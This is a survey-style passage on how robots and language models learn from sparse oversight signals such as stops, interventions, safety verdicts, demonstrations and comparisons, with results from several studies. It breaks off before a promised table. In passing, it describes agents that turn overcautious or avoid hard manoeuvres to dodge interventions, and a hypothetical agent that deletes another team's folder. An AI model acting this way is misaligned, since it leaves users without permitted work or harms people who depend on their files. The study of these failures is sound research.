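In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used stops to teach a small electric car to stay in its lane on a 250-metre private road. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The car's reward was its forward speed, so its total reward was the distance it covered before the episode ended.

| Method | Training episodes | Training time | Interventions over 250 m in the test |
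|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | None | None | 34 |
| Driving straight ahead | None | None | 11 |
| Learning from raw camera images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learning from compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 |

The car that learned from compressed images needed at most 11 stops. It covered only 195.5 metres in training, less than the length of the road, and then drove the whole route. These are the best results for each method, and the car was tested on the road where it had trained. The researchers had also already tuned the learning algorithm in a simulator, and the task was one of the simplest in driving.

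If the driver took over to let another vehicle use the road, they could also mark the episode as void and restore the car's earlier settings. This distinguished such stops from those caused by the car's mistakes.

Kendall and colleagues warned that interventions become rare as the car improves, which weakens the signal. They also pointed out that a car rewarded for avoiding interventions might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic.

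Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) collected far more stops for *LaND*. A person followed a small wheeled robot along 17.4 km of sidewalk for six hours and halted it 1,926 times, when it had hit an obstacle or driven into the street or a driveway, or was about to. Every half metre, the robot recorded a camera image, its steering and whether it was still driving itself. About 5.5% of the 34,800 records contained a halt, so each record could carry up to 0.31 bits, roughly six times as much as a frame in the Pong experiment.

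A neural network learned to predict whether the person would halt the robot, given an image and a planned series of steering commands. The robot then chose the commands least likely to lead to a halt. It had no other reward and no destination, but it drove better on sidewalks than both a robot that copied human driving and one that used Kendall and colleagues' method.

In this experiment, the network learned about a whole series of commands from each halt. During training, the researchers treated any action after a halt as another halt. Because halts were rare, they made half of the examples in each batch end in one so that examples without a halt would not outweigh them.

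### Stops that shorten the search

An agent with a task reward can waste most of its training in situations that a competent agent would never enter. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) studied an emergency stop that ends the episode, with no further reward, as soon as the agent enters one.

They proved that if the stop covers only situations that an expert never enters, the best behaviour left to the agent is at least as good as the expert's. If the stop also covers situations that the expert sometimes enters, that behaviour can fall short of the expert's by at most the length of the episode times the sum of the expert's chances of entering each of those situations. For example, if an episode has 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, and those chances add up to 1%, the shortfall is at most 1 point.

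In return, the agent has less to explore. A standard upper bound on the reward an agent loses while learning has a term that grows with the square of the number of possible situations, so removing half of the situations cuts that term to a quarter. In a small grid world, Ainsworth and colleagues put stops on the half of the squares that an expert was least likely to visit. Two standard algorithms then learned much faster and ended up only slightly worse. The stops also kept agents from learning bad habits. Without them, an agent that had to balance a pole began by spinning it as fast as possible, and a simulated cheetah often learned to flip over and scoot along instead of running.

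In these tests a program, not a person, placed the stops, using records of an expert's behaviour. Ten recorded episodes were enough in the grid world. The theory also covers stops placed by a live supervisor, but the experiments do not show how well a person would place them.

### A model of when people stop an agent

A supervisor usually halts an agent because of what it seems about to do. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a formula for the probability of a stop:

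P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α · E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]).

Here s is the agent's current situation and π is its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The sum runs over future steps, c(sₜ, aₜ) is the danger of the agent's action t steps from now, and E is the average over possible outcomes. If the supervisor is wrong about the agent's policy, π is the policy they believe it has.

The supervisor's caution depends on α, which sets how strongly they react to danger, and γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead they look. Suppose the only danger is one collision, with a danger value of 1. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the chance of a stop is 63% at the moment of collision, 28% five steps before it and 10% ten steps before it. Raising γ to 0.97 increases the chance at ten steps from 10% to 52%. Keeping γ at 0.8 and raising α to 3 increases the chance at five steps from 28% to 63%.

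The agent records the situations in which the supervisor stopped it and the policy it was following each time, and keeps a second record of the times the supervisor stayed silent. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how dangerous each feature of its surroundings is. When the agent is five steps from a suspected hazard, the supervisor has a 72% chance of staying silent if the hazard is real and a 100% chance if it isn't, so one silence is weak evidence that there is no hazard. Ten such silences on separate approaches favour "no hazard" by about 26 to 1.

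Poletti and colleagues tested stop signals with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among five hazards. The robot knew the reward for reaching the goal but not where the hazards were. It first trained for 500 rounds on the goal alone, then had 100 sessions with a simulated teacher, which responded ten times per session with either a stop or silence. After these 1,000 responses, the robot earned about five times as much reward as the best of three agents trained without a teacher for 500, 2,500 and 5,500 rounds.

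This shows that the stops helped, but not how they compare with other kinds of feedback, because the other agents got no feedback. The teacher also followed exactly the formula that the robot assumed, with α = 1 and γ = 0.8, and a person might not follow it.

To check the formula against people, Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a robot that collided with at most one hazard in each. The volunteers indicated whether and when they would stop the robot. The researchers published the comparison for four of the videos. In three of these, the median human stopping time was close to the formula's prediction for at least one of four values of γ. In the other, the second video, none of the four values matched well.

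This test was lenient because no single value of γ had to fit all the videos. The volunteers were also watching recordings and had nothing to lose if they reacted late. A deployed agent would have to estimate its own supervisor's caution. The second video also suggests that people sometimes react to something the formula leaves out.

### Which step was to blame

Overseers often give a verdict only at the end of a task. If an overseer watches a whole clean-up and then calls it unsafe, the agent has to work out which of its hundreds of steps was unsafe. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

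Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, proposed a simple solution called RLSF. The evaluator labels a stretch of behaviour unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. RLSF gives every step the label of its stretch and then estimates the chance that a kind of step is safe as

appearances in safe stretches / all appearances.

Suppose a server agent checks the disk at the start of every clean-up, and the overseer calls 60 of its 100 clean-ups unsafe because the agent deleted another team's folder. Deleting such folders appears only in unsafe clean-ups, so its estimated chance of being safe is 0%. Checking the disk appears in all 100 clean-ups, 40 of them safe, so its estimate is 40%. RLSF treats anything under 50% as unsafe, so the agent would wrongly conclude that it must not check the disk.

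If the labels are accurate and cover every kind of step, RLSF may forbid a safe step but never permits an unsafe one. These mistakes can last, though. When Chirra and colleagues let the program keep only its recent labels, the agents became too cautious. The researchers suspect that the agents avoided steps they had wrongly judged unsafe, and so never got the labels that would have corrected the error. In theory, any agent that gets feedback only on what it tries has the same problem.

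Judging shorter stretches reduces the mistakes but requires more verdicts. In one task, a simulated robot had to circle without crossing two lines, and the evaluator gave one verdict per 500-step episode. RLSF needed about 890 verdicts. The robot earned 80% as much reward as the best run of an algorithm that knew the safety rule, and it broke the rule on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for that run. In another task, the robot had to reach a goal among small obstacles, which it touched only briefly. Verdicts on long stretches worked badly, so the evaluator judged every step of about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each. At one second per verdict, a person would need 91 days to give these roughly 7.9 million verdicts.

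A script gave all these verdicts. Even 890 is a lot for a rule that consists of two lines. An agent that knew it was looking for two lines could have found them with a few dozen well-chosen questions. The learned rule did carry over to other machines. A four-legged robot trained with the rule that RLSF had learned from a simpler robot broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained with the true rule, but it also earned less reward.

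RLSF works only if the number of violations the overseer will tolerate is known. Low and Kumar (2025) dropped this requirement in *TRACES*. Their overseer gives each episode one label, which is "unsafe" if the violations add up to more than a hidden limit. The program estimates a factor between 0 and 1 for each step and multiplies the factors to get the chance that the whole episode was safe. If three steps have factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance is 45%, and the third step accounts for most of the risk.

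TRACES kept violations under the hidden limit of 25 in all 12 simulated tasks. RLSF could run on eight of the tasks, and TRACES needed fewer labelled episodes than RLSF in six of those, for example 5,735 instead of 15,227 for a walking robot, but more in the two simplest. Low and Kumar first trained both programs on an existing collection of episodes, and a script again supplied the labels.

The program assigned some blame to most of the real violations, but far more to the few steps just after the total passed 25. All 26 violations were equally bad, and removing any one of them would have changed the verdict.

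Later work has begun to replace scripted feedback with feedback from people. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) trained agents on several types of feedback, some of it from people, and report that the agents behaved safely and earned high rewards.

### Learning from an intervention without copying it

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on the fact that somebody intervened, not on what that person did next. It gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, when it would do better to learn not to get that close. In *RLIF*, the agent gets a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention, 0 for every other step, and no task reward. Because reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, the agent also learns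 to avoid earlier steps that tend to lead to an intervention.

Luo and colleagues compared this with imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's actions. In the versions they tested, a simulated expert corrected the agent during its attempts, and the agent learned to copy the corrections. They varied the expert's skill, measured on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. In the table, "well-timed" means the expert usually intervened when its own action was clearly better than the agent's, according to a separate estimate of how good each action was.

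| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, well-timed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | Best of four versions of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 79.1 |
| | About 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| | About 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking on two legs | About 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 112.7 |
| | About 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 69.7 |
| | About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 20.1 |
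| Hopping on one leg | About 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| | About 40 | 108.4 | 103.9 | 42.7 |
| | About 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

With well-timed interventions, RLIF scored highest in eight of the nine rows and roughly tied in the other. Its lead was small when the expert was good and very large when the expert was poor. Copying a poor expert's corrections could even do harm. In the pen task, an agent that only copied demonstrations scored 54.1, while the best agent that also copied the weakest expert's corrections scored 28.5.

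The timing of the interventions mattered just as much. With random interventions, RLIF did worse than imitation in the pen task at every level of expertise, though only slightly worse at the lowest. It still did well in the hopping task, which the −1 signals can't easily explain, since random interventions don't indicate which actions are bad. The agent may have learned the task from its other training data, which included a small starting dataset and the steps recorded while the expert was in control.

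A proof in the paper supports the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues consider an overseer who judges by one standard and acts by another. Suppose behaviour matching the overseer's judgment would fall 5 points short of the best possible, and the overseer's own actions fall 60 points short. RLIF is then guaranteed to fall at most 5 points short and imitation at most 60, plus an error term that is the same for both methods. If the overseer acts as well as they judge, the two guarantees are equal.

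So RLIF beats imitation when an overseer can recognise a mistake but can't show the agent what to do instead. This is common in robotics, where people steer machines clumsily by remote control. One operator trained a real robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The arm succeeded every time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes. In a separate task, it learned in seven rounds to unfold a cloth 95% of the time.

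These results are evidence that richer feedback does not always teach more, but they do not show that a correction contains less information than a stop. Every correction in the experiment began with an intervention, so the imitating agents also had access to the timing. They made little use of it and treated the expert's clumsy movements as correct. An agent that used both the timing and a realistic model of the expert's skill should do at least as well as one that used only the timing.

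Later robot systems have moved towards using both. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, which stores people's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience for reinforcement learning. *UniIntervene++* trains a second program to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as backup. Saunders and colleagues had also handed blocking over to a program nine years earlier.

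### Where the task came from

An agent whose only goal is to avoid being stopped can succeed by doing nothing. The experiments avoided this problem in different ways.

| Study | What made the agent do the task | Who gave the stops or verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Game score | Two of the researchers |
| Kendall and colleagues | Reward for forward speed | A safety driver |
| Kahn and colleagues | The robot controlled only its steering | A person walking behind it |
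| Ainsworth and colleagues | Task reward | A program |
| Poletti and colleagues | Task reward | A program |
| Chirra and colleagues | Task reward | A program |
| Low and Kumar | Task reward | A program |
| Luo and colleagues | Interventions against inferior actions, plus starting data | A program, and a person for the real robot |

In the first seven studies, the stops marked a region the agent had to avoid, and something else gave it a reason to move. The overseers in those studies stepped in when the agent was doing something dangerous or forbidden. Only RLIF used interventions to teach the task itself. It could do so because its overseer stepped in whenever the agent's action was clearly worse than the overseer's own, so standing still would also have drawn an intervention.

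Ainsworth and colleagues distinguish stop signals that depend only on a robot's location from those that also depend on time. If the signal stops the robot only in places an expert never visits, the robot can sit at its starting point forever, because the expert starts there too. If the signal also takes time into account, it ends the episode after a few idle steps, because the expert would have left by then.

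An overseer can teach more with a stop button by pressing it for wasted effort as well as for danger. But the overseer then has to know of a better action, watch closely enough to notice that the agent isn't taking it, and interrupt harmless work.

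## Experiments comparing ways to teach a robot

To find out how much more a robot learns from fuller feedback than from a veto, researchers have to teach the same robot the same task with each. Larian and colleagues made this comparison for halts in a small grid world. Studies with more realistic robots have not included halts, and the closest feedback they tested is a yes-or-no verdict on a finished attempt.

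Most of these studies also counted replies, not minutes, and the ranking can depend on the unit.

### Critiquing a pizza

In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2023) taught a simulated robot to arrange toppings on a pizza. The teacher was a program whose preferences depended on six features, such as how much of the surface the toppings covered. In each session, the robot asked for one kind of feedback 20 times. For a demonstration, the program arranged the toppings itself, and for a comparison, it picked the better of two pizzas. For a correction, it could move the robot's toppings but not add or remove any. For a critique, it only labeled the robot's pizza good or bad.

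The table gives the average similarity between the robot's final pizza and the teacher's ideal, with the standard deviation over ten sessions. A similarity of 1 is a near-perfect match. In these rows, the robot and the teacher used the same form of reward function.

| Form of the reward function | Critiques | Corrections | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weight for each feature | 0.19 ± 0.28 | 0.43 ± 0.34 | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
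| Weights for low, middle and high values of each feature | 0.29 ± 0.36 | 0.36 ± 0.28 | 0.70 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| A weight and a target value for each feature | 0.59 ± 0.22 | 0.72 ± 0.15 | 0.84 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Critiques came last in all three rows. In six other combinations, where the robot assumed the wrong form, critiques came last in four and corrections in two. Demonstrations always came first. Because there were only ten sessions and the results varied widely, the gap between critiques and corrections could be partly chance, but in the table, the gap between demonstrations and either of the other two is too large for that.

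The test favoured demonstrations, because each one showed the robot the ideal pizza, which was also the answer to the test. It also put critiques at a disadvantage. The program called a pizza good if its score was above the midpoint between the best and worst scores the program expected, and it revised the worst score as the robot's work changed. The same pizza could therefore be called good early in a session and bad later. The robot's formula did not include a moving threshold, so the robot may have misinterpreted some of the critiques.

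A veto also differs from a critique in that it would show that a pizza was worse than no pizza, while a critique of "bad" could mean only that the pizza was below the midpoint.

Callaghan also let the robot choose among the four kinds of question by how much information it expected from each. This gave an average of 0.93 (last row of the table), slightly below demonstrations alone. Eleven people then taught the robot in person, with ten questions per session. It learned the pizza task well, but in a spacecraft-landing game, the version with only a weight for each feature seemed to get worse as the teaching went on.

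### One demonstration, then questions

The robot with target values usually asked for demonstrations first and then switched to comparisons, as Jeon and colleagues' simulated robot did. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built this order into a method called DemPref. A person first shows the robot the task once or a few times, and the robot updates its belief about the reward function. The robot then shows the person pairs of paths and asks which path in each pair they prefer, choosing each pair to narrow down the remaining candidate reward functions.

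Palan and colleagues tested the benefit of demonstrations with a simulated teacher, repeating each condition eight times. A robot that had one demonstration and asked 10 questions learned as much as a robot without a demonstration that asked many more:

| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration | Comparisons saved by one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 | 20 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 | 25 |
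| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 | 10 |

Three demonstrations were better than one for landing and, early on, for driving, but worse for the robot arm. Good demonstrations were harder to produce for the arm, and several poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong reward function.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved a theorem about the order. Let V be the person's values and D a demonstration. Let A be the answers to questions that the robot chose after seeing D, and B the answers to questions that it chose without seeing D. Then

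I(V; D, A) = I(V; D) + I(V; A | D) ≥ I(V; D) + I(V; B | D) = I(V; B, D).

The demonstration adds the same amount of information in both orders. A robot that has already seen the demonstration could still ask the questions behind B, so its best questions are at least as informative as those.

The hidden spending limit from the earlier example shows the difference. Suppose the limit is $437, and a demonstration reveals that it lies between $401 and $500. An agent that starts with questions proposes $501, $251 and $376 and learns that the limit is between $376 and $500. The demonstration then leaves 100 candidates, the same number as without the questions. An agent that sees the demonstration first can use its three questions to halve those 100 candidates three times, leaving at most 13.

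The inequality is guaranteed for a single question. For a series, it is guaranteed only if the robot plans all its questions together. DemPref picks them one at a time, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed to find the best series. The theorem also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration at any point, but a teacher who had seen the robot's mistakes might demonstrate exactly what it had got wrong.

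Bıyık and colleagues tested the order of demonstration and questions in four simulators, with 100 random reward functions in each, one error-free demonstration and up to 15 questions. Starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving out the demonstration was much worse, especially when the robot had asked only a few questions.

They also point out that the theorem extends to other sources of information. A robot should use whatever information it can get without asking before it chooses its questions. An agent under veto-only oversight should therefore read the company's written rules and old logs before it makes proposals.

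### Questions that people can answer

DemPref originally selected pairs of paths where, by the robot's estimate, the person was equally likely to prefer either one. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical paths meets this standard perfectly, although the answer would teach the robot nothing. In their example, a car estimates that its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. An answer to whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would halve that range, but hardly anyone could give one.

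Choosing questions by expected information gain avoids this problem because that measure subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's, so the identical pair scores zero. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in two simulators and 12 people with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulators, they also preferred what the robot had learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

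The estimate that one demonstration saves 10 to 25 comparisons came from the older method, so it probably undervalues well-chosen comparisons.

Vetoes have the same problem, because an overseer who is indifferent to a proposal may as well flip a coin.

Asking for a ranking can yield more information per question. In Palan and colleagues' driving and landing simulations, a robot that asked for a ranking of three paths learned as well as one that asked for the best of five. This fits the number of possible replies, since three paths can be ranked in six orders, which give up to 2.6 bits, while a choice among five gives up to 2.3 bits. The teacher also has fewer paths to watch.

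In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot tells the person which features to consider. It gives each feature in a comparison a number for how much that feature influences the answer. When the robot interprets the person's choice, it ignores any feature whose number is zero.

Suppose path A keeps a robot arm further from a laptop, while path B is quicker. A person who chooses B might think speed matters more, or might not care about the laptop at all. If the robot asks the person to ignore speed and they choose A, it learns that they want the arm to stay away from the laptop. The reply still provides at most one bit of information, but that information is about a known feature. The method assumes the person can ignore speed.

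An agent could ask for vetoes in the same way. It might ask whether the overseer would object to deleting another team's folder if the folder were backed up. If the overseer said yes, the agent would learn that the missing backup was not the only problem.

### A robot that chooses how to ask

In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) designed a robot that chooses both the kind of question and its content. Before each question, it finds the most informative demonstration, comparison, correction and yes-or-no question it could ask for, then picks the best of the four. The researchers tested it on four simulated problems, using a program that made no mistakes as the teacher. The robot asked 20 questions in each of ten runs.

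When every kind of question carried the same penalty, the robot asked few or no yes-or-no questions. In three of the problems, it asked for one demonstration and then almost only for comparisons. The fourth problem did not allow demonstrations, so the robot asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons.

The robot that could ask several kinds of question learned better, on average across the problems, than robots that could ask only one kind, and better than DemPref with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when it had to ask every question from the same starting position. A second demonstration from the same position adds little because it looks much like the first.

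Yes-or-no questions may have had an unfair disadvantage here too. The teacher said "yes" to a path if it ranked in the top quarter of those the teacher had sampled. If the robot proposed paths at random, the answer would be "no" three times in four, so each reply could carry at most 0.81 bits. But the robot treated "yes" as though the teacher had chosen that path over every alternative, so it drew too strong a conclusion from each approval.

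Fitzgerald and colleagues then gave each kind of question a cost: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no question. With these costs, the robot asked many more yes-or-no questions. In one problem it asked them mainly at the start, in another mainly in the middle, and in a third throughout. The costs were illustrative and did not come from timing people.

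The robot divided the expected information by the logarithm of the cost, which shrinks the differences between costs. Suppose a demonstration costs 20 and would give 3 bits, while a yes-or-no question costs 5 and would give 1 bit. With natural logarithms, the demonstration scores 3/ln 20 = 1.00 and the question scores 1/ln 5 = 0.62, so the robot asks for the demonstration. But four yes-or-no questions would cost the same as the demonstration and could give up to 4 bits. If the robot divided by the cost itself, the question would score higher, at 0.20 to the demonstration's 0.15.

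Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract each question's cost from the information it is expected to provide. They prove that the robot should stop asking when this difference is negative for even the best question. If every question had a cost of 0.2 bits, an agent would stop once its best remaining proposal had only a 3% chance of a veto, because the reply could provide at most 0.19 bits.

### Six replies of up to three kinds

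In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) gave each method they tested six replies. The robot arm had to carry a cup of coffee to a goal while staying either close to the table or away from a laptop. A neural network learned the reward function without being given a list of relevant features.

Every reply was used to train the network to score some paths higher than others. For a demonstration, the researchers generated slightly distorted copies of the person's path and trained the network to score the original higher. For a correction, they trained it to score the corrected stretch above both distorted copies of that stretch and the robot's own attempt. For a comparison, they trained it only to score the chosen path above the rejected one.

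In a test with 15 simulated teachers, two replies of each of the three kinds worked better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds (p < 0.05). Corrections alone also worked better than demonstrations alone, the reverse of the order in Callaghan's pizza task. Mehta and Losey attribute the advantage of corrections to the robot updating its reward function after each one, so that the next could address a mistake it was still making, whereas the demonstrations all came before the first update.

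Fifteen people then taught a physical arm, with five people on each of three tasks. Everyone used four methods and gave six replies with each. Mehta and Losey's method used two replies of each kind. It had lower regret than two of the three alternatives on two tasks, and lower than all three on the remaining task (p < 0.05). The methods also used different learning algorithms, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of the replies. The simulation isolated that effect better because it included seven versions of the same algorithm.

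Two of the alternatives let people choose between full demonstrations and corrections. After two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from the intended behaviour that participants kept demonstrating the whole task. A correction saves work only when the robot is already close to doing the task correctly.

Teaching and training took about 10 minutes with Mehta and Losey's method and with one of the alternatives, but more than 15 with the other two. The extra time went to computation, so the total time for six replies could differ a lot even when people did similar work. Participants did not rate any of the alternatives as significantly easier than Mehta and Losey's method.

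Feedback more detailed than a veto was less useful when the robot lacked a relevant feature. In another test, ten simulated teachers each gave a physical arm one demonstration and 19 corrections. One method had a feature for distance to the goal but none for the laptop, so it treated every correction as information about the goal. The neural network did better on that task. When the robot had all the relevant features from the start, methods that relied on them did at least as well as the network.

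A third method could learn missing features, but it needed ten extra demonstrations for each feature. Mehta and Losey did not count these demonstrations among the 20 replies. Even with them, the method had higher regret than the network when a feature was missing.

### Ten thousand of each

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* is a much larger comparison of six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. It covers ten simulated environments, including some with robots that run, hop and swim, and uses 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback, all generated by programs.

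When the feedback contained no errors, the two descriptive kinds generally produced the best robots. Demonstrations were best for the swimming robot. Comparisons, the usual choice for training from human feedback, had no general advantage.

These descriptions were average rewards for groups of similar moments, not sentences. The researchers sorted up to 500,000 moments from the recorded behaviour into 10,000 groups, with one description for each. A person would have to put a number on thousands of combinations of joint positions and movements, and the researchers acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect. The study extends work by Sumers and colleagues on evaluative, instructive and descriptive language, which used a simple problem of choosing among options with unknown rewards.

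Even with equal numbers of replies, the amount of information could also differ, because a rating from 1 to 10 can give up to 3.3 bits and a comparison at most 1. The paper defines a two-valued rating, which would have been closer to a veto, but the experiments used the ten-point scale.

The researchers then added random errors. For ratings, comparisons and descriptions, they did this by disturbing the underlying rewards, and for demonstrations they disturbed the recorded positions and actions. In a simulated running robot and a simulated walking robot, the errors changed how closely the learned reward functions matched the true one:

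- Ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than descriptions.
- Demonstrations were less accurate to begin with but changed less, so they became more competitive as errors increased.

Moderate errors sometimes improved the behaviour of robots trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors stopped the program from giving too much weight to tiny differences between attempts.

A person might make quite different mistakes from those in the simulation, where comparisons mostly went wrong when two attempts were nearly equal. People also click the wrong button when the difference is obvious, and according to the paper, its method may underestimate such errors.

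The ranking also depended on what the researchers measured. Some humanoid robots performed almost as well as the expert even though their learned reward functions matched the true one poorly. A four-legged robot learned a reward function close to the true one but still performed worse than the expert. As in Skalse and colleagues' theory, an inaccurate reward function can still be good enough for one task.

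Using more kinds of feedback also did not always help. Averaging the reward functions from all six kinds worked as well as the best single kind for the running robot, but no better than the average single kind for a walking robot. In preliminary trials, smaller combinations that left out corrections often did better than any single kind they contained.

### Counting minutes

Palan and colleagues' study with human teachers shows that the ranking of teaching methods can depend on the unit of measurement. Fifteen people taught a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each taught it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because a simulated robot had learned about equally well from both.

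Teaching with demonstrations alone took 5 replies, compared with 16 when 15 comparisons replaced four of the demonstrations. Which method took less time depends on how long a demonstration takes. The computer needed about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so the 15 comparisons meant about 11 minutes and 15 seconds of waiting. They therefore took longer than the four demonstrations they replaced unless each demonstration took at least about 2 minutes and 49 seconds, even without counting the time to watch the paths and choose.

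A faster computer could reverse this. If it generated each comparison in 5 seconds and the person took 20 seconds to watch and choose, 15 comparisons would take 6 minutes and 15 seconds. The comparisons would save time if a demonstration took more than about a minute and a half.

The participants judged that the robot did the task better after the mixed teaching (p = 0.02), and they would rather use it again (p = 0.02). Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. After five demonstrations, the robot often gave too much weight to avoiding the block, and when the block was closer than in training, it sometimes did not try to reach the goal. The two methods were equal with a simulated teacher but not with people. Participants did not find either method significantly easier (p = 0.30), and several complained about the wait.

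If watching takes up most of the teacher's time, a yes-or-no verdict has an advantage over a comparison, because the teacher watches one path instead of two. A comparison gives at most 1 bit of information, or half a bit per path. A flawless verdict can give more than half a bit when the chance of a veto is between about 11% and 89%. At a 3% veto rate it gives much less, so a well-chosen comparison would be a better use of the teacher's time.

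## Experiments giving language models verdicts or explanations

A language model can learn from feedback by reading it in the conversation. Developers can also use the feedback to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Much of this training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, and a program marks the whole attempt right or wrong.

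### One bit per attempt

A model that learns this way absorbs only about one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman wrote with colleagues at the AI company in 2025. The argument covers policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. After the model writes an attempt τ, the method changes the parameters in proportion to

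G = S · Adv, where S = ∇ log p(τ).

S is the change that would make the model more likely to write the same text again. Adv, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Let R be the unknown rule that decides which attempts are right. Given the model's training history, the information that the update contains about R has this limit:

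I(G; R | history) ≤ I(S, Adv; R | history) = I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv).

The first step follows from the data-processing inequality, since the method computes the update from S and Adv. The second holds because the model generated the attempt before it was marked, so S contains no information about R beyond what was already in the history. The last holds because the information can't exceed the entropy of Adv, which is at most log₂ B bits if Adv can take B different values, or one bit for a plain right or wrong, regardless of the model's size.

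As with vetoes, the limit drops when the verdicts are predictable. It is 0.19 bits per attempt for a model that succeeds 3% of the time, and zero for a model that never succeeds.

A model that learns to copy written examples can absorb up to about one bit of information per token. If an attempt contains thousands of tokens, a model trained with reinforcement learning absorbs roughly a thousand times less per token.

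Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which provided at most about 670 kilobytes by the same measure.

If the model absorbs so little information, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. At the smallest size, rank 1, the adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits in the MATH run.

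Training rank-1 adapters reached the same accuracy as training all the parameters, on MATH and on a set of grade-school problems. In a larger experiment with another model and harder problems, adapters of different sizes and full training progressed almost identically. When the models were trained to copy written examples, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

These results fit the one-bit count but don't prove it. A small adapter would also be enough if each verdict provided more information but the model needed only a simple change. Thinking Machines also points out that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A method that trained the model to predict what happens after each action could learn much more from one attempt.

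### What a few bits can change

Verdicts can improve a model a great deal. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used them to raise a model's accuracy on MATH from 63% to 76%.

One explanation is that a verdict provides at most one bit of information, but that bit is about whether the attempt succeeded. A model that copies a 1,000-token solution may absorb hundreds of bits, but most of them concern wording and layout.

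A well-trained model may also need only a few bits. If it already uses the right method in one attempt out of eight, selecting that method takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the first success should come after about eight attempts. If it uses the right method only once in a billion attempts, selecting it still takes only about 30 bits, but the first success should take about a billion attempts. Verdicts therefore work well for strengthening something the model already does sometimes, but very badly for teaching something it almost never does.

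If the same is true of conduct, vetoes may select among values that a model already represents but can hardly teach it new ones. A model trained on many accounts of lost files probably has some tendency to ask before deleting things, and a few vetoes could turn that into a habit. But the model would have to learn local facts, such as which team needs which folder, one vetoed proposal at a time.

When an agent reads "deny" in the conversation and its parameters do not change, the policy-gradient argument does not apply, but the entropy ceiling still does.

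### Learning only from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only on its wrong answers, which is the closest of these experiments to learning from refusals. The model wrote eight attempts at each training problem. One version of the training made right answers more likely and ignored wrong ones. Another only made wrong answers less likely, so right answers had no effect, like actions an overseer allows without comment.

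The table gives the percentage of test problems that the model answered correctly at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. AIME is a harder mathematics contest. The last row is for GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem.

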